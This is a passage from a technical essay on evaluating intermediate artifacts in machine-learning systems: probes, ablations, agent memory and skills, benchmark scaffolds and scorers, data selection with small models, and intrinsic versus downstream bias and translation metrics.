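The autoencoders did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers corrected such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar faults with ordinary probes.

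In a reply to the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that these experiments don't test whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not help a probe restricted to a few of them, and that failure would count against the idea that classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the units, for example by removing those related to gender from a classifier that guesses people's jobs. But Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well for that task.

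A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had changed priorities because of several failures, and that autoencoders built to be useful should help with tasks people care about. This is a good reason to stop funding a tool, but it doesn't answer Marks's point about what the tool has found. Another reader suggested that a model might have a concept close to, but different from, "harmful intent" as the researchers labeled it. A unit for that concept would be a real feature of the model but would still do worse than a probe trained on those labels. The reader proposed testing whether the units predict what the model will do, such as refusing a request. The DeepMind researchers had also considered that harmful intent might not be a simple concept inside the model.

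Usefulness can therefore mislead in both directions. Partly random autoencoders do fairly well on standard tests, and an accurate one could perform worse than a linear probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues add that future autoencoders may be useful even if current ones are not.

### When a feature layer hides extra information

Developers sometimes build the features into a network themselves. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as whether a bird has red wings, and then identifies the species from those estimates alone. If it identifies species accurately, the concepts appear to be enough for the task.

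Suppose two species both have red wings and match on every other concept. The first part of the model could learn to give "red wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both values round to "yes", so every concept is correct. The second part can still distinguish the species by testing whether the value is above 0.94. This is called concept leakage because the values carry information about the species when they are supposed to describe only the wings.

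Training both parts together makes leakage more likely, since the training algorithm adjusts the first part to reduce the second part's errors. The first part's values can also carry far more information than yes-or-no concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, while ten values between 0 and 1 with two decimal places have about 10²⁰. Training the parts separately stops this adjustment, but leakage can still occur. If the values happen to differ between species, the second part can learn to use the difference.

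One test for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and retrain the second part. In the example, the two species would then look identical, and if they were equally common, the model could identify at most half of these birds correctly. Replacing the estimates with the true concepts, a form of oracle substitution, would have the same effect. Leakage also makes the model harder to correct. If a birdwatcher changed 0.91 to 1 to confirm that the wings were red, the model would switch to the wrong species.

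### When removing a part understates its role

Researchers often test whether a network uses one of its parts by ablating that part (switching it off or replacing its output) and measuring how much the result changes. This can give the wrong answer if later layers respond to the change.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They first estimated how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's chosen word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt, reran the later layers, and measured the change in the word's score. For most layers and prompts, this change was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

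In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. (Attention layers bring in information from other words in the text.) Other late layers, which normally reduced the chosen word's score, reduced it less. Suppose one layer adds 5 points to the score, a second subtracts 2 and a third adds 1, for a total of 4. If removing the first layer makes the second subtract nothing and the third add 2, the total is 2. The score falls by only 2, even though the first layer contributed 5.

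Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes dormant backup components that become active when the main component is removed. While the network is intact, a completely dormant backup looks like an irrelevant part. The proposed method therefore removes the main components first, then looks for others whose removal now matters much more than before. Adding the backups to an incomplete account of how a model performed one language task reduced a measure of the account's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

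Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They varied the strength λ of a signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed). They propose that a later unit's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ

Here *b* and γ are fixed numbers for each unit. If *b* is 1 and γ is −2, the unit lowers the answer's score by 1 when the signal is normal and raises it by 1 when the signal is neutral. Someone who saw only these two results might think the unit had started to compensate for the change in the signal, although it followed the same rule in both cases.

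They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these worked against it. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at other strengths well. However, they had chosen units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Their result also doesn't rule out dormant backups in other tasks. Under either explanation, a small effect from removing one part is weak evidence that the part does little.

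The same problem occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that models for tables of data often recovered after skipping a middle or late layer, but usually not after skipping an early one. A small effect can also mean that several parts shared the job from the start. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that removing the five components most clearly involved in continuing repeated text destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of that ability, depending on the model.

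Ablation can also leave the information intact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines the common practice of finding a feature with a probe, deleting the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the network performs worse. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe stops working, but a new one can read the second copy. If the network uses the first copy, its performance collapses, and if it uses the second, nothing changes. The information is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needed it.

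Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. When Jiang deleted one direction, the bracket networks lost close to a third of their accuracy, even though the information was still there. A new probe on one of these networks was still 100 per cent accurate. A more thorough method keeps deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy under this method, but less than 3 per cent when equally many random directions were deleted. One of these models had lost only 0.02 per cent on one task when Jiang deleted a single direction. The more thorough method can still miss information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

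### Five things a network can do with a quantity

A probe and an ablation answer different questions. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, distinguishes five: whether a quantity can be recovered from the network's activity, whether the network computes it exactly, whether it is available to the prediction, whether further training preserves it, and whether the final prediction is reliable.

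Tsiokos trained small networks on an invented game. Each board has four records, and each record adds a weight to one of five slots. A low total in the first slot switches a hidden mode off, a high total switches it on, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. The mode determines how likely the next board is to have a low, medium or high total in that slot, and the network has to predict these probabilities. Tsiokos knew the correct totals and probabilities for every board and counted a board as misread when the network treated it as the wrong category. The rows below come from different versions of the network, each trained three times.

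| Question about the totals | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are they recoverable? | Probe a network trained only to predict | First total right on 97–98% of boards |
| Are they computed exactly? | Train the network to output the totals too | All five right on 79–84% of boards |
| Does the prediction have access? | Connect that output to the prediction | Misread boards fall from 331, 725 and 637 to 259, 69 and 58 |
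| Are they preserved? | Train an exact network further on prediction alone | 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases still right after one update |
| Is the prediction reliable? | Supply the exact totals | One run in three meets every criterion |

The first network learned mainly what the task required. Training made the first total much easier to decode with a linear probe, while the probe's accuracy on the other four fell from about 30 per cent to between 5 and 10. A stronger probe still decoded those four correctly about 38 per cent of the time, so the drop doesn't show that the network had discarded them.

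The network's average performance was almost perfect, but after some sequences of boards its predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. The correct probabilities for the two modes differ by exactly 0.25, so in the worst cases the network was about as wrong as if it had chosen the wrong mode with full confidence. A probe that read the first total would not have revealed these errors, since they could come from the network's memory of earlier boards.

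The connection experiment is the best evidence about access, because the disconnected networks already produced mostly correct totals, but their predictions did not receive them. In another version, the part that calculated the totals kept learning along with the prediction, and misreads fell further, to 117, 43 and 39. The totals may have become more useful, but leakage could also account for some of the gain. In the preservation test, Tsiokos blocked the prediction's errors from changing the part that calculated the totals, and all 1,555 cases stayed right, so those errors had caused the damage.

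Tsiokos gave the networks the same exact totals in two forms. They misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 boards when each possible value had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when each total was written as a fraction of the maximum. A correct quantity can therefore look bad when the system that receives it can't use it well. These networks had only about 40,000 parameters and played one game, so the results provide little evidence about large models.

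## Which experiments separate a part's contribution from the rest of the system?

An experiment that changes the artifact also tests how well the consumer can use it, as Tsiokos's two forms of the exact totals illustrate. Five designs help separate the artifact's contribution from the consumer's. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. In it, *Y*(*a*, *c*) is the average end score when consumer *c* uses artifact *a*.

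| Design | What it estimates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the artifact | *Y*(*a*, *c*) − *Y*(none, *c*), the gain from having it | One more run of the end task |
| Substitute a placebo | *Y*(*a*, *c*) − *Y*(placebo, *c*), the gain from its content | One more run and a suitable placebo |
| Substitute an oracle | *Y*(oracle, *c*) − *Y*(*a*, *c*), the gain still available | One more run and a known correct artifact |
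| Cross artifacts with consumers | The effect of each, and how they interact | A run for every combination |
| Inspect the artifact | How far it departs from the truth | Correct values from an independent source |

Inspection comes last because it can show that an artifact is correct without relying on any consumer. But it can't show whether the artifact is useful.

### Removing or replacing the artifact

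Withholding an artifact usually changes other things too. Without a memory store, Barbara's assistant receives a shorter prompt and may guess or admit that it doesn't know. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) reviews comparisons of agents with and without skills, which are reusable instructions or small programs. In one comparison, the method that supplied the skills also added a verification step and changed the actions available to the agent, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the skills.

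A placebo avoids some of these side effects, such as the shorter prompt. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that save notes to files because the system periodically clears their conversation. The researchers copied each run at the first clearing and continued it with the original notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from another task. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and the other task's notes by 11.5. Most of the benefit therefore depended on notes that suited the task. But the 11.5 points are a net figure, because notes from a similar task can contain both useful general advice and misleading details.

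The success rate with a placebo is often a poor estimate of the compensation rate *s*₀, because real errors differ from random content. If a share *w*_k of wrong artifacts have error *k*, and the task succeeds with that error at a rate *s*_k, then

*s*₀ = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*_n *s*_n

(In this formula, *s*₁ is the success rate with error 1, not with a correct artifact.) Suppose half of all wrong stores contain both of Barbara's titles, and the assistant answers correctly with 90 per cent of them. The other half contain only the old title, and the assistant answers correctly with 10 per cent of them. The compensation rate is then 0.5. A placebo made from another user's entries might force the assistant to guess, giving a success rate of 0.2. If the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time with a correct store, a developer who used the placebo's rate would conclude that a success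 multiplies the odds of a correct store by 4.75, when the true factor is 1.9.

A placebo can also make it look too easy for the rest of the system to compensate. In the search experiment, agents did much worse with misleading documents than with none. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The same agent succeeded 23.0 per cent of the time without skills, 40.0 per cent with useful skills and 20.0 per cent with harmful ones written for the same purposes. With so few tasks, the difference between 23 and 20 per cent could be chance. GPT-5.5 wrote the harmful skills for the experiment, so they may not resemble the bad skills that agents write by mistake. A better estimate would use wrong artifacts that the system has actually produced, in proportion to how often each error occurs, but finding them requires direct inspection.

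An oracle doesn't show that any feasible upgrade would achieve the same gain, as we saw with the true depths in the driving system. It also tests only one correct artifact when there may be many. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) studied systems that translate a user's request into English before an English-language model acts on it. They kept only requests that the model handled correctly in human-written English, so they could attribute failures on the translated requests to the translation.

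Their own check of the errors suggests that this wasn't always fair. The English-language model was at fault for 25 per cent of the errors they examined in turning questions into database queries, 20 per cent in question answering and 5 per cent in tracking a user's goals through a conversation. In one case, the model handled "nonstop" flights in the human version but failed when the translation used "direct", which was also a reasonable wording.

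### Crossing three stores with two consumers

Testing several artifacts with several consumers shows whether the best artifact depends on the consumer. Suppose developers have three memory stores. Store A contains only current facts, store B also keeps outdated facts with their dates, and store C is like A but has gaps. The developers test each store with a simple program that copies the first matching entry, and with a language model. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers:

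| Store | Simple program | Language model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 80 | 65 |

A store's effect is its average minus the overall average, which gives +10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. In the same way, the consumer effects are −15 for the simple program and +15 for the language model. If these effects simply added up, the simple program would score 65 + 10 − 15 = 60 with store A. It scores 70, so this pair has an interaction of +10. The general formula is

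interaction = score − store average − consumer average + overall average

For the simple program, the interactions are +10 with A, −10 with B and 0 with C. For the language model, they are −10, +10 and 0.

Whether A or B is better depends on the consumer. A scores 30 points higher with the simple program, because B's outdated entries cause errors there, but B scores 10 points higher with the language model, which can read the dates. A developer who looked only at the averages would choose A for both consumers. Consumers account for 63 per cent of the variation in the six scores, while stores and the interactions between stores and consumers account for 19 per cent each.

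*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that changing one factor at a time can't detect interactions. Someone who started with store A and the simple program would try store B, see the score fall to 40, and go back to A. Switching to the language model would then raise the score to 80, and they would never try store B with the language model, which scores 90.

A crossed experiment still covers only the chosen questions and consumers, and it needs enough data. With 100 independent questions per combination, B's 10-point lead over A with the language model has a standard error of 5 points, so it could be chance. The interaction would be much clearer, because the gap between A and B changes by 40 points from one consumer to the other.

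### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how causes produce effects, uses the same comparisons. An indirect effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a direct effect doesn't. Suppose an upgrade replaces the simple program with the language model, which also rewrites the store from A to B, and the score rises from 70 to 90. The store is the mediator, and the total effect is 20 points.

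- The direct effect comes from changing the consumer but keeping the old store: 80 − 70 = +10.
- The indirect effect comes from changing the store but keeping the old consumer: 40 − 70 = −30.
- The interaction is what remains: 90 − 80 − 40 + 70 = +40.

These add up to 20. But with the new consumer in place, the indirect effect is 90 − 80 = +10. So the new store is harmful or helpful depending on which consumer we hold fixed. A developer who has already decided to use the language model needs the +10 figure.

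In studies of people, researchers can't observe what would happen if someone received a new treatment but the mediator kept its old value, so they rely on strong assumptions. Software developers can often run this comparison directly by saving the old store and giving it to the new model. This is harder when the consumer also changes the store during the task, because a saved copy then leaves out part of the normal process.

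Researchers have also applied mediation analysis to the parts of a single model. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of text generation in which the layer that first turns words into numbers had a stronger effect on gender bias than other layers.

### Interactions in real systems

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models under each of three skill conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination passed in full.

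| Model | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 44.0 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

Skills written by people helped two models slightly but lowered GPT 5.4 Mini's score by 4.5 points. Skills written by a language model gave the best score with all three, so the choice of model affected whether human-written skills helped, but not which condition was best. Most of the differences are too small to rely on without repeated runs.

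An interaction between components can also hide a component's importance. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) compared 96 configurations of a system that retrieves documents and answers questions. Neither the prompt nor the retrieval method had a significant effect on its own, but particular combinations of them seemed to matter.

With more components, researchers sometimes summarise each one's contribution by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the gain from adding the component over every possible order of adding the components. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses it to evaluate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and reports that combining modules with high values gave predictable improvements.

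*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components and found more interference. On school mathematics problems, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.194, memory +0.015 and planning −0.057. The best combination, which left out memory and planning, scored 43 per cent. The four components other than planning scored 42 per cent together, and adding planning to make all five lowered the score to 24 per cent. Like a store's average in the invented example, a Shapley value can hide large differences between combinations. Memory raised the score by five points when the agent had only tools and reflection, but lowered it by one when the agent also had the reasoning component. These two differences could easily be due to chance, since the agent answered only 100 questions with each combination.

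The number of runs grows quickly with the number of components. Five components that can be on or off have 32 combinations, and five with three options each have 243. Each combination may also need several runs because the same configuration can score differently each time, which *CAFE* (2026), a framework for running such experiments, takes into account. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests running a carefully chosen subset when the full set is impractical. The subset can still provide estimates of the main effects and some of the interactions.

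### How a scaffold and a scorer hid each other's faults

Testing a benchmark's own components in different combinations can show what its scores measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads simulated trade records, removes duplicates and totals, and submits the rest. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

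The scaffold, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, did most of the task by retrying failed downloads, removing duplicates and submitting the results. The scorer had a separate fault. It checked the submission's format and the agent's own report, but not whether the records were correct. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a well-written report scored 0.648.

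Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold so that the model made these decisions, and changed the scorer so that it compared the records with the truth. They tested seven models with every combination of scaffold and scorer, running each five times on a task with duplicate records.

| | Original scorer | Comparison with true records |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 0.987 for every model | 1.000 for every model |
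| Model makes the decisions | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical, correct data, so a better scorer could not have distinguished them. The scorer's fault also didn't show, because it matters only when a submission is wrong. With the new scaffold, four models still submitted perfect data, but the original scorer gave them scores from 0.768 to 0.948. It gave 0.523 to Llama-3.3-70B, whose records were all wrong.

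Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the scaffold and the scorer needed repair. I agree for measuring how good the data is, but the scaffold's fault did more harm to the ranking. With only the scaffold changed, the original scorer still put the four perfect models first, followed by GPT-4o, whose true score was 0.400, and then Llama. Changing only the scorer left every model tied.

The new scaffold also made the models write out all the records themselves. In an intermediate version where the program wrote the file, Llama had retrieved about 83 per cent of the records. Its score of zero may therefore come from trouble producing the file rather than bad decisions about the data.

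Not all scorers have this fault. Zhang and colleagues found that the official scorer for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, correctly rejected wrong answers and wrong database changes. But switching between the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench changed the same model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. Each model ran only 15 tasks per scaffold, so chance could explain much of this variation.

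### Choosing training data with small models

A training dataset is also an intermediate artifact, used by the training run. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers often train a small model on each and choose the dataset that produces the best one. They usually train all the small models with the same settings to make the comparison fair.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that which dataset gives better results can depend on the training settings. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public dataset, and on a version with repeated text removed more strictly. At one common learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the original dataset gave better results, but at a slightly higher rate the stricter version did.

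They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in the model's error on test text is approximately

−η*g* + η²*k*/2

Here *g* measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce the test error, and *k* measures how much the error's curvature counteracts the improvement. Suppose dataset 1 has *g* = 3 and *k* = 4, and dataset 2 has *g* = 2 and *k* = 1. Dataset 1 reduces the error more at a learning rate of 0.1 (by 0.28 against 0.195), but dataset 2 reduces it more at a learning rate of 1 (by 1.5 against 1). The ranking changes at a learning rate of 2/3, even though the datasets stay the same.

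Comparing datasets under identical settings is like testing the memory stores in the crossed example with only one consumer. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should compare each dataset at its own best settings, because the team that trains the large model will tune its settings to the chosen data. For the three memory stores, this would mean comparing the best score in each row, so B would win with 90.

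Tuning every small model is expensive, so they suggest using a very low learning rate, where *g* dominates. They ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlations were below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. The study took more than 20,000 training runs. Its largest models had a billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at the scale of current leading models.

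### Do direct measurements predict end results?

Direct inspection avoids these problems with consumers, but its measurements may be poor. Language researchers have often checked whether intrinsic scores predict end results. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016) did this for word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The usual intrinsic test compares the similarity of two words' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are.

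One experiment tested nine sets of word vectors on three tasks, including labelling parts of speech. The sets differed in how many neighbouring words the training program considered, from 1 to 30. Scores on six of the eight main similarity tests correlated negatively with performance on all three tasks. For one of these tests, MEN, the correlations were between −0.83 and −0.98, so using it to choose vectors would have been worse than choosing at random. For another test, SimLex-999, the correlations were between 0.85 and 1.00.

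Chiu and colleagues suggest that most of the tests rewarded the wrong property. MEN rates "rain" and "storm" highly because they are related, though they don't mean the same thing. A wide range of neighbouring words helps a program learn such relations, while a narrow range helps it learn a word's grammatical role, which the three tasks needed. The tests might have predicted success at grouping documents by topic. The nine sets differed in only one setting, so the strong correlations mostly reflect one trade-off and don't show how the tests would rank vectors in general.

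*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) scored word vectors by comparing them with linguistic features labelled by experts, and this score predicted downstream results better than word similarity did. Poliak also cites studies from 2018 and 2019 in which some intrinsic scores for word vectors correlated with downstream results.

### Measuring the right kind of bias

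Research on fairness had a similar dispute. WEAT, a common intrinsic measure, tests word vectors for stereotypes. For jobs, let *s*(*t*) be the average similarity of the job word *t* to male words minus its average similarity to female words. WEAT adds up *s*(*t*) for stereotypically male jobs and subtracts the total for stereotypically female ones. A higher result means a stronger stereotype.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT with bias in complete systems across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. One task was working out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. They advised researchers to measure bias in the final application rather than with WEAT.

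Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often measured different stereotypes. WEAT compared words for subjects such as mathematics and art, while the pronoun test was about jobs. They found that WEAT's correlation with the pronoun test was between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original word lists, and rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 with lists of the jobs in the test.

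This comparison changed the vectors as well as the measure. Katô and Miyao made their vectors more or less biased by using word lists that matched each version of WEAT, so the low and high correlations come from different sets of vectors. Changing how strongly mathematics is linked to men may barely affect a test about jobs, whatever the measure. A strong correlation also doesn't show that a good score means no bias. Even when WEAT was 0, the pronoun systems scored about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

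Matching the words didn't help with detecting hate speech, where WEAT's correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this task depends on whole sentences, because a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful. With matched words, WEAT was therefore informative about one downstream task but almost uninformative about another.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, also improved some correlations by matching what the scores measured. When they used words about toxicity instead of general unpleasantness, the correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race stayed at 0.41, and that test could include only about 12 of their 19 models.

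Their experiments also show that the end score itself can be unreliable. With the same model and prompts, raising a setting that makes generated text more varied increased the share of sentences classed as negative from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. Unless researchers also control such settings, a low correlation with the end score can't discredit an intrinsic measure.

A high correlation also needs checking, since it may come from using the same data for both scores. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong relationship, but measured the intrinsic score on a different dataset. The relationship disappeared, with one score explaining only 2.5 per cent of the variation in the other (*r*² = 0.025).

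### Is the measure wrong, or is the property unimportant?

An accurate measurement of a property may fail to predict the end result because the downstream consumer doesn't use that property. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether eight language models associated certain Chilean surnames with high social status. Seven gave significantly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones when asked how likely a person was to have attended a prestigious school or university. The gap reached 62 percentage points for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

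The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities that were identical except for the applicant's name. The association was real but had little effect on these decisions. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. Results for the other three were less certain but showed no consistent advantage.

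The correlation between association and decision effects was 0.201 across the eight models. This is weak evidence on its own, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects were also nearly all close to zero, which left little variation to predict. The matched profiles are better evidence because they measure the surname's effect directly, but they don't rule out an effect in other decisions, such as those where the applicant's file has less information.

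Machine translation provides examples of both a faulty measure and a downstream system that tolerates errors. Moghe and colleagues tested whether nine automatic scores could predict when a translated sentence would make the end task fail. On a correlation for yes-or-no predictions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction, the highest result for any score and task was 0.262. These results concern individual sentences, so they don't show that the scores are useless for comparing whole translation systems.

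They then examined cases where the COMET-DA score flagged a translation as bad but the task succeeded. The translation had no error in 49 per cent of these cases for database queries, 54 per cent for question answering and 73 per cent for tracking a user's goals. COMET-DA had often penalised a correct paraphrase, which is a fault in the measure whatever task uses the translation.

In most of the remaining cases for goal tracking, the translation had left something out, often only a polite phrase. COMET-DA correctly detected these omissions, but the task didn't need the missing words. An assistant that has to reply courteously might need them. Grammar errors also did little harm to database queries or goal tracking, but they could lead to wrong answers in question answering.

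COMET-DA also missed errors that affected the task. It gave a high score to a translation that dropped "United Airlines" from a flight request, and it often failed to detect small mistakes in names, such as "Lester" for "Leicester", which sent the user to the wrong place. Developers can measure how much the mistakes in names matter by correcting only the names in each translation and rerunning the task. If the end score rises, accurate names matter to the system that uses the translations, and a metric that often misses wrong names is a poor guide to their quality for that system.
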